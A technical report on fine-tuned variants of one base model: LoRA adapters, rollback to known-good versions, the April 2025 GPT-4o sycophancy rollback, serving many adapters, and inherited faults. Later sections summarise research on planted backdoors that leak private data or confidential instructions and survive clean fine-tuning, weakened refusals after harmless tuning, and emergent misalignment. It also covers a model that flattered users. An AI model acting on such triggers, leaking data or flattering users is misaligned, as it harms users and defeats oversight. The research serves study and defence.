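# Fine-tuned variants of one AI model: reverting them together and carrying fixes to them

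## Base models, adapters and the known-good version

Fine-tuned variants are versions of one AI model that its developer, or the developer's customers, have trained further for particular jobs. A bank might run one that sorts complaints while a hospital runs another that drafts discharge letters, and both might descend from the same general-purpose model. Fine-tuning is popular because adjusting an existing model costs much less than training a large one from scratch. But if the shared model has a flaw, its variants may have it too, and restoring an older version of the shared model does not by itself fix them. Each variant has its own weights and tests, and often a different owner.

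### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, arranged in large grids (matrices). To produce text, a computer turns the words so far into numbers, multiplies them by one matrix after another, and converts the result into a guess at the next word or part of a word. During training, a program compares the model's guesses with the right answers, changes each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers don't choose the individual values, so when a model behaves badly, there is usually no faulty line of code to correct, unlike in ordinary software. Engineers can instead train the model further or go back to weights saved earlier.

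The *base model* is the shared trained model from which people make variants. Some writers use the term only for a model that has had its first round of training but hasn't yet been taught to hold a conversation. In the wider sense, a finished chat assistant is also a base model once somebody builds on it. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of data. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, a guide for app developers, suggests 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and upwards of 5,000 for a complex one.

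A full fine-tune can change every weight, so it produces a complete new model as big as the original. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives storage figures for GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. One copy takes up about 350 gigabytes, so a hundred fully fine-tuned versions take up about 35 terabytes. An *adapter* needs far less storage. It is a small set of added weights that changes the behaviour of a base model whose own weights stay frozen. Each GPT-3 adapter took up about 35 megabytes, so the base and a hundred adapters together took up about 354 gigabytes.

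### The LoRA formula

Those small files were adapters of the kind that Hu and colleagues introduced, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which has since become the most common kind. Take one weight matrix W of the base, with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning adds to it a matrix of changes of the same size, in which every entry is free to take any value. LoRA allows only changes that are the product of two thin matrices:

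W′ = W + BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Whoever trains the adapter chooses r, the *rank*, which is usually far smaller than d and k. Training changes B and A but not W. For an input x, the layer's output is Wx + BAx, which is the base layer's output plus a correction. (In practice the software also multiplies the correction by a fixed constant, which can be treated as part of B.) B starts as all zeros, so when training begins the correction is zero and the variant behaves exactly as the base does.

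The adapter is small because B and A are thin. If W is 4096 by 4096, it has 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B and A each have 4096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, so the adapter for this matrix has 131,072, about 0.8% as many as W. Doubling the rank doubles the adapter's size.

BA has as many entries as W, but each of its columns is a combination of the same 16 columns of B, so the correction can change the layer's output in only 16 independent directions out of 4096. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that a new task needs few directions, and for GPT-3, where the full rank is as high as 12,288, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough.

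Whole adapters are roughly the same size relative to their base models as in the worked example. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) used rank 16 throughout Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 1.7 billion weights, and the resulting adapter had 17.4 million numbers, or 35 megabytes. For large hosted models, *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025) also puts the usual adapter at around 1% of the base, so an adapter for a 200-gigabyte base is still about 2 gigabytes.

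### Separate, merged, and tied to one base

An operator can keep an adapter as a separate file and have the serving software compute Wx and BAx side by side. One copy of the base in memory then serves many adapters, and removing one of them doesn't change the base. Alternatively, the operator can *merge* the adapter into the base by computing W + BA once and storing only the sum. A merged variant runs as fast as the plain base because it needs no second multiplication, but it takes up as much space as a full fine-tune and looks like one, since nothing in the stored matrix marks which part came from the base.

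Whether to merge an adapter into the base model or keep it separate often depends on its traffic. Jaiswal and colleagues studied a company where five adapters drew more than 70% of the requests to one popular base model. They suggest merging such busy adapters and giving them their own servers, while the rest, each with well under 1% of the requests, continue to share servers.

Restoring a saved copy of the original weights is a safer way to undo a merge than subtracting the adapter. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA from the merged matrix gives back W, but this requires someone to have kept B and A. Computers also store weights with limited precision, so rounding can leave the recovered matrix slightly off.

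Turning an adapter into a usable model requires the base it was trained on, because BA is a difference from that base's weights, W, and has meaning only relative to them. Suppose the developer retrains the base a little, so that W becomes W + D. If the matrices still have the same shape, the old adapter loads without an error and the software computes W + D + BA. But B and A were trained so that W + BA would give good answers, and that training did not take D into account.

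An adapter seems to lose a fair amount of its benefit, but not all of it, when its base model is updated. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter on an 8-billion-weight Llama model from Meta, then trained the base further on four bodies of text in turn, from biomedical papers to news. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the old adapter did worse on each updated base than on the original. It still did better than the updated bases did without an adapter, so some of what it had learned carried over. Chen and colleagues copied adapters personalised to single users onto an updated base with different weights but the same architecture. The copied adapters were only 7.2 percentage points less accurate on average than the old pairing, but they changed 23% of the answers that the old pairing had got right.

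An old adapter generally will not load on a new base model that has different layers. Apple's guide told developers to train a separate adapter for each version of the toolkit because each version matched particular releases of the on-device model. Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27 of its operating systems, according to a reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum.

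### Known-good versions and rollback

Software engineers' standard response to a bad release is a *rollback*, which means replacing the current version with an earlier one. The version to return to is the *known-good version*, an exact, stored version that passed the tests its operator relies on.

*Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) describes the rule Google's reliability engineers followed, which was to roll back first and investigate second. An engineer who instead writes a quick patch to "roll forward" while users are complaining is likely to make mistakes. Even a patch that works produces a release that has missed the usual testing, and it takes the service further from its known-good state. The rule works only if rollbacks are easy and carry little risk, so Hilton advised any team that had not rolled back for a few weeks to practise by doing so while nothing was wrong, to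 find out what breaks.

A rollback typically breaks the fit between two parts. In Hilton's example, a new release needs a change to the layout of a database. If the release fails after the database has changed, the old program returns to a layout it wasn't written for and that nobody has tested it with. More generally, anyone who builds on a component has to plan for its owner rolling it back. Adapter owners depend on a base model in this way, and they often have no say in when it changes.

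The parts of an AI system that have to fit together include more than the weights. *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (2026) lists what one would have to record to reproduce a model's behaviour: the checkpoints (saved weights) of the core model and the adapter, the tokenizer that cuts text into units, the rules for choosing and stopping output, and any stored memory or search index the model uses. Restoring only some of these may produce a combination that has never run before. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) concludes that rollback should be a tested recovery procedure, with the older configuration and the compatibility information packaged together in advance. It adds that some effects of a bad version cannot be undone, such as certain actions already taken in outside systems, and that operators should identify these before switching the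 version on.

"Known good" therefore means that one exact combination of weights, and of anything else that shapes the output, passed a particular set of tests. The label does not carry over to the same adapter on another base model, and it does not cover faults that nobody tested for.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

The best-documented rollback of a large AI model, OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update, shows how a rollback works and that a "known-good" version is good only in a limited sense. OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished by Friday. The updated model was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the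 update, reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of every conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

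Automated evaluations of the update had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI decided to launch anyway. None of the tests that governed the launch measured sycophancy. The company's early view was that several changes had together caused the sycophancy, though each had looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer to hear that they are right.

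The restored version had not passed a launch test for sycophancy either, because none existed. It had been in service without a comparable outcry, and OpenAI called its behaviour more balanced, which is decent evidence that it was better than the update. OpenAI later built a sycophancy measurement, and its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave the most recent GPT-4o a score of 0.145, against 0.052 for the main model of the next generation (lower is better). That GPT-4o may have differed from the version restored in April, so the score does not evaluate the rollback itself, but it does suggest that the older line of models had a milder case of the same fault. According to the system card, OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the model that stayed in production, so users got the old weights with new instructions.

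This rollback was relatively easy because a single company owned the model, ran it on its own servers and still had the previous weights. That June, according to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI also withdrew a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content.

Neither the bad GPT-4o update in April nor its reversal changed customers' own variants, because these were trained on a dated snapshot that OpenAI had offered for fine-tuning, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, whose weights predate the update by more than eight months. A separate name in OpenAI's model list, chatgpt-4o-latest, pointed to whatever version ChatGPT was using at the time, so an application that called this name should have received the flawed version and then the restored one without its owner doing anything.

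If the flaw had been in the dated snapshot, recovery would have been much more complicated. Restoring an older base would not have fixed a merged or fully fine-tuned variant, which carries its own copy of the weights, and it would have put every separate adapter on a base other than the one it was trained on. This raises two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether an operator can revert a *fleet*, meaning all the deployed variants that descend from one base, together, so that each variant lands on a tested combination. The second is whether, if the developer repairs the base instead, the repair reaches the variants that people trained while it was still flawed.

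## How one base model becomes many deployed variants

A fleet can grow quickly because several companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer supplies examples and pays for the training, and the provider supplies the base model, the processors and usually the servers that run the finished variant. OpenAI and Apple have pulled back from offering fine-tuning to outside customers, but Microsoft, Amazon and Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, expanded their services in 2026.

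### Who sells fine-tuning, and the case for buying it

Microsoft lets customers tune OpenAI's models and several from other developers. In spring 2026, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed seven closed OpenAI models and four whose weights anyone can download, including Ministral-3B from the French developer Mistral. That May, Microsoft moved one kind of tuning for GPT-5 from a private preview to a restricted general release. Customers can rent managed hardware or use a "serverless" product, for which Microsoft charges from $1.70 per million input tokens (words or parts of words). Customers can't download a model they tune with the serverless product, but only they can use it, and they can delete it at any time. According to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, tuned versions of those two models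 have hundreds of users and handle trillions of tokens.

Amazon sells fine-tuning through Bedrock, its service for running AI models. According to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*, Bedrock added reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model on scores for its answers, in December 2025 and extended it to open-weight models in February 2026. Since July 2025, customers have also been able to pay for a custom model by the token instead of reserving capacity for it. This probably affects the number of variants more than the new tuning method does, because a variant that few people use costs little to keep.

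Thinking Machines Lab has built its business around customisation. Its *One Year of Tinker* (2026) reports that the Tinker service opened in October 2025 with 14 models and has since added more than 20, ranging from 4 billion to a trillion weights. The company ended the waiting list in December 2025 with its *Tinker* announcement. Customers write their own training program, which calls four functions on the company's machines to generate text, calculate changes to the weights, apply them and save the result. In July 2026 the company also released its own open model with 975 billion weights, which *Inkling* (2026) presents as a model for people to make "their own". Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports growing demand for open-weight models from companies that want cheaper AI they can adapt.

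The sellers argue mainly that businesses need consistent behaviour more than extra general intelligence. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) grants that prompts and document retrieval are powerful but says "they do not change model behavior", whereas fine-tuning does. Taken literally, this is wrong, since OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy within hours by editing a system prompt. A better argument for fine-tuning is that an operator has to send a prompt with every request and can fit only so many examples into it. Training can use thousands of examples once, after which shorter prompts and often a smaller model are enough.

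Some of the reported savings are large. Microsoft credits tuned models with cutting the document company Docusign's cost per document by more than half and doubling its speed. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* page, the investment firm Bridgewater tuned an open model, Qwen3-235B, to filter financial information. The tuned model averaged 84.66% accuracy on six tasks, against 78.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at about a fourteenth of the running cost. The vendors picked these examples, and newer general models may match Bridgewater's accuracy, though a fourteenfold difference in cost would be harder to close.

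In *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, Thinking Machines Lab also makes a moral case for AIs "as diverse and distributed as people themselves are". The company argues that most AI comes from a handful of places and is then frozen, so the people it serves have little part in shaping it. If AIs become that diverse and distributed, no single company will be able to revert them all.

### A fine-tuning job, step by step

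Microsoft's service is a good example because its documentation covers the whole process. The customer first uploads a text file in which each line is a sample conversation with the desired answer. Microsoft accepts as few as ten examples but recommends starting with 50 good ones and says hundreds or thousands work best.

The service then screens the data. Microsoft's 2025 *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If harmful material exceeds a set severity, the job fails and the customer pays nothing.

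Next, the customer selects a dated version of a base model, and the service trains a LoRA adapter on it, which takes minutes to hours. After each pass through the data, the service saves a checkpoint. Each checkpoint is a complete working version of the variant, and the customer can deploy any of the last three. One training job can therefore produce several versions that behave differently.

Before the customer can deploy the fine-tuned model, the service runs simulated conversations with it and blocks deployment if it gives harmful answers too often. Customers cannot change the thresholds. The service records only whether the model may be deployed, so someone investigating a fault later could not look up how close the model came to failing the test.

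The finished variant gets an identifier such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14.ft-b044a9d3cf9c4228b5d393567f693b83, which consists of the dated base model followed by the fine-tuning job. Someone with permission to deploy then chooses a separate deployment name, which the customer's application calls. The owner should therefore be able to roll back by putting an older variant behind the same name, without rewriting the application. Microsoft charges by the hour for hosting and removes a deployment that has had no requests for 15 days, but it keeps the variant, so the owner can deploy it again.

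Keeping the finished weights is safer than planning to repeat the fine-tuning job. The customer can fix the *seed*, the number that controls random choices during training, but Microsoft warns that results may still differ in rare cases. The safety screening can also change. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported rerunning a job on GPT-4.1 mini with an old dataset and the same seed and settings. The earlier model had passed OpenAI's safety check, but the new one failed. A reply said that OpenAI had since released an update to prevent this. This is only one report, but an operator who relies on retraining for recovery could have the same problem during an emergency.

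AI models can now do much of the work of fine-tuning themselves. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, describes a demonstration by Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small. The model wrote tests, prepared data, compared training methods, corrected its mistakes and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B in 4 hours and 17 minutes for $426. The tuned version's prediction error on unseen data was about 15% lower than the base model's. At that price, a company could reasonably order a variant for a single project.

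### Variants of variants

A customer can also start a new job from an existing variant. On Microsoft's service, the customer enters the variant's identifier, in the form base-model.ft-jobid, in place of the base model's name. Microsoft supports this only for OpenAI models. Amazon Bedrock has allowed customers to build on their own customised models since 16 October 2025.

Repeated tuning creates chains. Suppose an insurer tunes a general model on its house style, tunes the result on claims handling, and then has each national office tune that on local rules. If the service merges each adapter before training the next, a matrix in a national variant is

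W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₃A₃

where the three products are the corrections for style, claims and local rules. If the style data turns out to be faulty, withdrawing the style variant does nothing for the national ones, which still contain B₁A₁. Subtracting B₁A₁ from them is risky as well, because the service trained the later corrections with it in place. The insurer's claims variant is in effect a base model with a small fleet of its own, and a flaw can enter at any level. Microsoft lets customers copy checkpoints between subscriptions, so the links of one chain may sit in different accounts.

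A model can also descend from another through its training data. Amazon accepts *distilled* models, small models that learned from a larger model's answers, as starting points. A distilled model need not contain any of the larger model's weights, so restoring an older version of the larger model leaves it unchanged. The same applies to some of the large models that customers build on. Axios reports that Thinking Machines Lab used data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from China's Moonshot AI, in the last phase of training Inkling.

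### Serving many adapters from one base

Adapters save more storage as the number of variants grows. A model with 70 billion weights, at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so a thousand full copies take up 140 terabytes. One copy and a thousand adapters of 200 megabytes each take up 340 gigabytes, about 400 times less. If each adapter were instead 1% of the size of the base model, or 1.4 gigabytes, the total would be about 1.5 terabytes, still some 90 times less than the full copies.

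The operator keeps the base model in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models. Adapters stay in the server's ordinary memory or in storage, and the software copies one to the GPU when a request needs it.

Sharing the base also saves computing time if the software can process requests for different adapters together. According to Jaiswal and colleagues, early systems ran a separate GPU operation for each request's adapter, which left much of the GPU idle. Two research systems, Punica and S-LoRA, solved this. Suppose 32 requests arrive for 20 different adapters. The software groups the inputs by adapter and multiplies all 32 by W in one operation, so the GPU reads the largest matrix only once. It then computes the small correction BAx for each group, using that group's B and A, and adds it to the base's output. Punica contributed the batched calculation,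 and S-LoRA added a way to move thousands of adapters between ordinary memory and the GPU. A merged variant can't join such a batch because its matrix is no longer W.

Variants that share a server can slow each other down, though they don't alter each other's answers. Jaiswal and colleagues served a rank-8 and a rank-128 adapter from the same 7-billion-weight Llama model. The rank-8 adapter's 95th-percentile wait for the first word was 84% longer than on a server handling the same volume of rank-8 requests alone. They therefore built a scheduler that groups adapters of similar rank, moves them as demand shifts and lets servers fetch missing ones from each other. In a system like this, an operator who replaces a faulty adapter also has to clear the old copy from every server that holds one.

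A single GPU can serve over a thousand variants when their adapters are very small. *Scute* (Walker and Baraniuk, 2026) served 1,024 adapters, each for a separate customer, from one Llama model with 8 billion weights on an RTX A6000, a GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. It handled six requests per second while at least 90% of requests met a target of one second for the first token and a tenth of a second for each later one. Spread evenly, that is one request per customer about every three minutes.

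Instead of LoRA, half of these adapters used (IA)³, which multiplies some of the model's internal signals by learned numbers. The other half used VeRA, in which all adapters share one pair of random matrices and each learns only two short lists of numbers per layer. Each adapter took up a few megabytes. When converted to rank-64 LoRA, each took up 340 megabytes, and the standard software sustained only four requests per second. The tenants were synthetic copies with the dimensions of real adapters, which is fair for measuring speed but doesn't show whether 1,024 real customers would be happy with such small adapters. With VeRA, every known-good combination must also include the shared pair of random matrices, because the adapters would stop working properly if someone replaced it.

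### What production traffic looks like

The best public evidence about a large fleet of language models comes from logs that Jaiswal and colleagues obtained from an unnamed "Company X" for 22 to 29 October 2025. The company had more than a thousand adapters in production, supporting hundreds of products with millions of customers. In one region, five adapters received 72.4% of the requests to one base model. An operator could restore service for most users of that base by recovering those five, but would still have nearly all of the adapters left to check.

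Company X had trained adapters on customers' data, and rules about where that data may go restricted the adapters to particular regions. To revert its whole fleet, the company would have to work separately in each region, using only the servers available there.

An image-generation service at the Chinese company Alibaba had a similar long tail of rarely used adapters. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 24 days of the service's records from late 2024, covering 874 adapters and 86 base models. The busiest 5% of adapters accounted for 53.5% of all uses, while the median adapter appeared five times. Five uses are too few to reveal most faults, so for half of the adapters, having no recorded faults was weak evidence that they were good.

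Alibaba's users could also apply up to six adapters to one image. Testing every pair of 874 adapters would take 381,501 tests, and testing larger sets would add more. But people used few of the possible combinations. Only 1.6% of the records involved more than one adapter, and among the 274 adapters with at least ten uses, only 68 pairs occurred three or more times. After changing the base model, an operator could test those 68 pairs first and leave the rarer ones for later.

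### Adapters trained on a phone

With personalisation, there can be as many variants as users. A phone can in principle train its owner's adapter on their messages or corrections, so this private data never leaves the device.

Memory is the main obstacle to fine-tuning on a phone, and adapters greatly reduce the amount needed. Common training methods store four numbers for each weight they train: the weight, the change computed from the latest examples, and two running averages of past changes. At 4 bytes each, that is 16 bytes per weight, so fully fine-tuning a model with 1.7 billion weights would need about 27 gigabytes, more than phones generally have. The personal adapters that Chen and colleagues studied for a model of that size had 17.4 million weights, which would need about 280 megabytes. The phone must also hold the intermediate results of the calculation and the frozen base model,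 which takes up 3.4 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight or about 0.85 gigabytes compressed to 4 bits.

Keeping an adapter and its training examples on a phone protects the user's privacy, but it also limits what the base model's developer can do. The developer can ship a corrected base model, but it can't test the adapter with that model or retrain the adapter on its own servers. The phone would have to do both, using whatever examples it had kept.

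## What a variant inherits from its base and what tuning changes

A developer can always test its own base model, but many of the variants are on users' phones or in customers' accounts, where the developer cannot reach them. Experiments have found that many of a base model's faults survive fine-tuning and that tuning also adds many new ones, so testing the base can reveal some of a variant's faults but can miss others.

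### Inherited defects

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues gave the best-known statement of the inheritance problem in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They use "foundation model" for what this report calls a base model, one trained on broad data that others then adapt. They observed that almost all leading language systems already descended from a few such models, including Google's BERT. An improvement to one of these could benefit the whole field at once, but they warned that every adapted model also inherits its defects. Elsewhere they write only that AI systems "might inherit" the biases of a few models, a more careful claim that fits the later evidence better.

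A variant can be expected to inherit traits from its base, because fine-tuning changes weights only to reduce errors on the tuning examples. If a base gives bad tax advice and a hospital tunes it on discharge letters, none of the tuning examples correct the tax advice. The fault may fade anyway, because the weights that produce it also affect other outputs and may shift during tuning, but it may equally well stay. People have to measure how much of it remains.

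### Planted behaviour that survives tuning

The clearest measurements come from experiments in which researchers plant a harmful behaviour in a base model. The model shows this behaviour only when a certain condition arises. The researchers then tune the model on clean data and, because they know what to look for, can count how often the behaviour still appears.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, planted a behaviour in agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. The behaviour leaked users' private information. After training on thousands of clean examples, the agents still leaked it in more than 90% of trials on a customer-service benchmark and in 100% on a web-browsing benchmark. The clean training improved the agents' ordinary work at first, so an owner who watched only performance would have judged it a success.

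In another experiment, Boisvert and colleagues rewarded an affected agent for completing tasks. Its success rate rose from about 35% to 45%, but the rate of the planted behaviour stayed above 99%. The agent could finish a task and leak the data at the same time, so the reward did not discourage the leak.

Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, found weaker persistence. They planted a different behaviour, in which the model disclosed its confidential instructions, and then tuned the model to sort news articles. The behaviour fell to about 40%. The tuned model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, against 91.68% for one tuned from a clean base, so its accuracy did not reveal the planted behaviour.

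These two results don't give a general rate at which planted behaviour wears off, because the models, behaviours and tuning data all differed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, compared several kinds of attack under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with model size. One kind of attack that earlier work had reported as nearly always successful in larger models failed completely in models of 1 to 4 billion weights. An operator therefore can't look up how much of a planted fault its variants will keep. Even 40% would be bad for a bank whose assistant holds confidential instructions.

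Planted behaviour is also hard to train away. Its designer meant it to stay hidden, so ordinary tuning data rarely affects it. An accidental fault might be easier to train away if the variant's owner has examples that correct it.

Looking for the fault in the weights has not worked well so far. Boisvert and colleagues tested a published detector that compares the tuned weights with the base's and detects unusual activity along the differences. It caught every malicious case but flagged 97% of the harmless tasks on one benchmark and all of them on the other.

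### Inherited bias and ordinary errors

Biases that nobody planted also seem to come largely from the base. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the question pulls the answer towards it. They tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both their own tuning data and each other's, with three training runs for each pairing. The variants' biases grouped more clearly by base than by tuning data. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned on two shared datasets showed the same pattern.

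Tuning still strongly affected the size of each bias. The scores run from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no systematic bias. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds right, T5 went from −0.03 before its original tuning to 0.50 afterwards, and OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. A test of either untuned model would have found almost none of this bias. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that the first round of training leaves a latent tendency, which tuning then brings out or alters. That would explain why variants can share a bias that their base hardly shows, but the researchers did not observe the latent tendency directly.

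Some inherited habits are more persistent than others. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked models to make arbitrary choices and checked whether the most common answer stayed the same when they reworded the question. One model named the monarch every time they asked for a random popular butterfly, and in 93% of reworded requests, such as one for a butterfly to put on a birthday invitation. They call this a deep bias. The same model picked 42 as its random number 73% of the time but only 13% after rewording, which makes that bias shallow.

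Vo and colleagues traced when each kind of bias appeared in Olmo-3-7B, using weights its developer had published from four stages of training. Deep biases affected 9.8% of 4,442 questions after the first round of training and 12.6% at the end, while shallow ones grew from 8.0% to 38.9%. Using a LoRA adapter to make the answers more varied reduced shallow bias by 10.3 percentage points and deep bias by 4.5. A bias such as too many monarch butterflies in the answers is harmless, but the result suggests that the owner of a variant will find it harder to tune away a fault from early training than one from later training.

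A variant's biases can come from its tuning data rather than its base. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) examined models tuned to judge the sentiment of Bengali text and found that some tuning datasets produced a bias towards a particular gender, religion or nationality whatever the base. A company that finds such a bias in one variant should therefore check the tuning data first, because reverting the base would leave this kind of bias in place.

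There is less evidence about ordinary errors, such as a wrong date or a misread invoice. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that systems built from shared training data appear more likely to fail the same people, and raised the concern that systems built on a shared base model could do so too. When Chen and colleagues moved personal adapters to an updated base, many right answers became wrong although the adapters had not changed, which is a further hint that errors depend partly on the base. Variants of one base probably share many mistakes, but how many is still unclear.

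### Weaker refusals after harmless tuning

Fine-tuning can also damage behavior that worked in the base. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime, and further training on even harmless material can weaken those refusals.

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, which presents SafeTune, their software for testing and repairing tuned models. They trained LoRA adapters on harmless data for four small open models and averaged each variant's refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests. Fifteen of the 16 variants refused less often than the model they came from. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

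| Base model | Refusal rate before tuning | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Training on code barely affected Qwen3-4B, but it cut Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 78.1% to 13.6%. An owner could not have predicted these results from the base or the subject of the data alone. Seth and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the small differences may be chance, but a fall of 64.5 points is hard to attribute to chance.

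*SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in the same direction. After five models were tuned on four ordinary language tasks, the rate of harmful responses rose by 7.7 percentage points on average. There were exceptions, such as GLM-4-9B, which gave slightly fewer harmful answers after being tuned to classify news.

General tests can miss the damage that matters most to a particular business. Seth and colleagues also tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell from 91.5% to 87.5%, which an owner might accept. But the tuned model refused none of the prompts designed to provoke unfair lending, and 95.8% of its answers to them justified a decision by a trait such as the applicant's sex or religion.

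The untuned model refused only 8.3% of the same prompts and gave discriminatory justifications in 66.7% of cases. The lending variant inherited this serious fault and tuning made it worse, even as the score for the quality of its decisions rose from 0.341 to 0.524. Reverting to the untuned model would have undone the worsening but left the inherited fault.

### Why safety tests disagree

*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, found no consistent loss of safety across 235 variants of four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The variants were all tuned on harmless conversations. Their safety scores fell by an average of 2.58 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which was not statistically significant.

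That average covers four tuning methods with different results. LoRA and (IA)³ tended to preserve or improve safety, while two prompt-based methods, which train extra inputs without changing the model's weights, more often reduced it. LoRA matters most in practice. Taraghi and colleagues collected the settings of almost 50,000 adapters from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and found that about 96% used LoRA.

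The base model's starting score also matters. The Mistral model scored 55 before tuning, against 94 for Llama, so it had much more room to improve, and LoRA often improved it. Only the Gemma model got significantly worse on average. The changes also differed by kind of harm, which the averages don't show. Answers to requests involving fraud, privacy violations, adult content and child abuse became less safe overall, while answers about malware became safer.

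Taraghi and colleagues and Seth and colleagues may both be right, because they measured different things. Seth and colleagues mostly counted refusals. Taraghi and colleagues used another AI model to judge whether each answer was safe, and an answer can be safe without being a refusal, for example if it explains why the request is dangerous. The tuning data also differed, and Taraghi and colleagues took their conversations from datasets that others had already cleaned.

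Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, showed that the choice of test can determine whether a tuned model appears safer or less safe than the original. After they tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems, it gave fewer harmful answers than the original on the SORRY-Bench benchmark but more on a set of harmful prompts from BeaverTails, another benchmark. The same AI judge marked the answers on both. Results also varied between benchmarks for Seth and colleagues' medical variant of Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 79.5% of harmful requests on one and 22.1% on another.

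Results also depend on the judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used one judge that checked for harmful content and another that checked only whether the model had complied. For the smallest model, with a billion weights, the two judges' scores often moved in opposite directions during training.

Some apparent safety failures are broken answers. After learning to answer multiple-choice science questions with a single letter, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights often replied to harmful requests with a single letter too. The judge marked many of these replies unsafe, though they contained no harmful information. The measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% in the original model to 49% in the most accurate science variant, and a good part of that rise may come from such mistakes.

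A variant's safety can also depend on when training stops. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally got worse during the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered, sometimes to the original model's level. Two checkpoints from the same training job may therefore need to be judged differently.

Harmless tuning probably weakens refusals more often than it strengthens them, at least in small open models, but the size of the effect varies too much to predict. The most useful comparison is between a variant and its own base on the same tests, with more than one benchmark and with people reading some of the answers.

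### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on computer code with security holes. The tuned model's answers to unrelated questions then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world, neither of which appeared in its training data. They called this *emergent misalignment*, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intended.

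The size of the original effect depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the figure was 6%.

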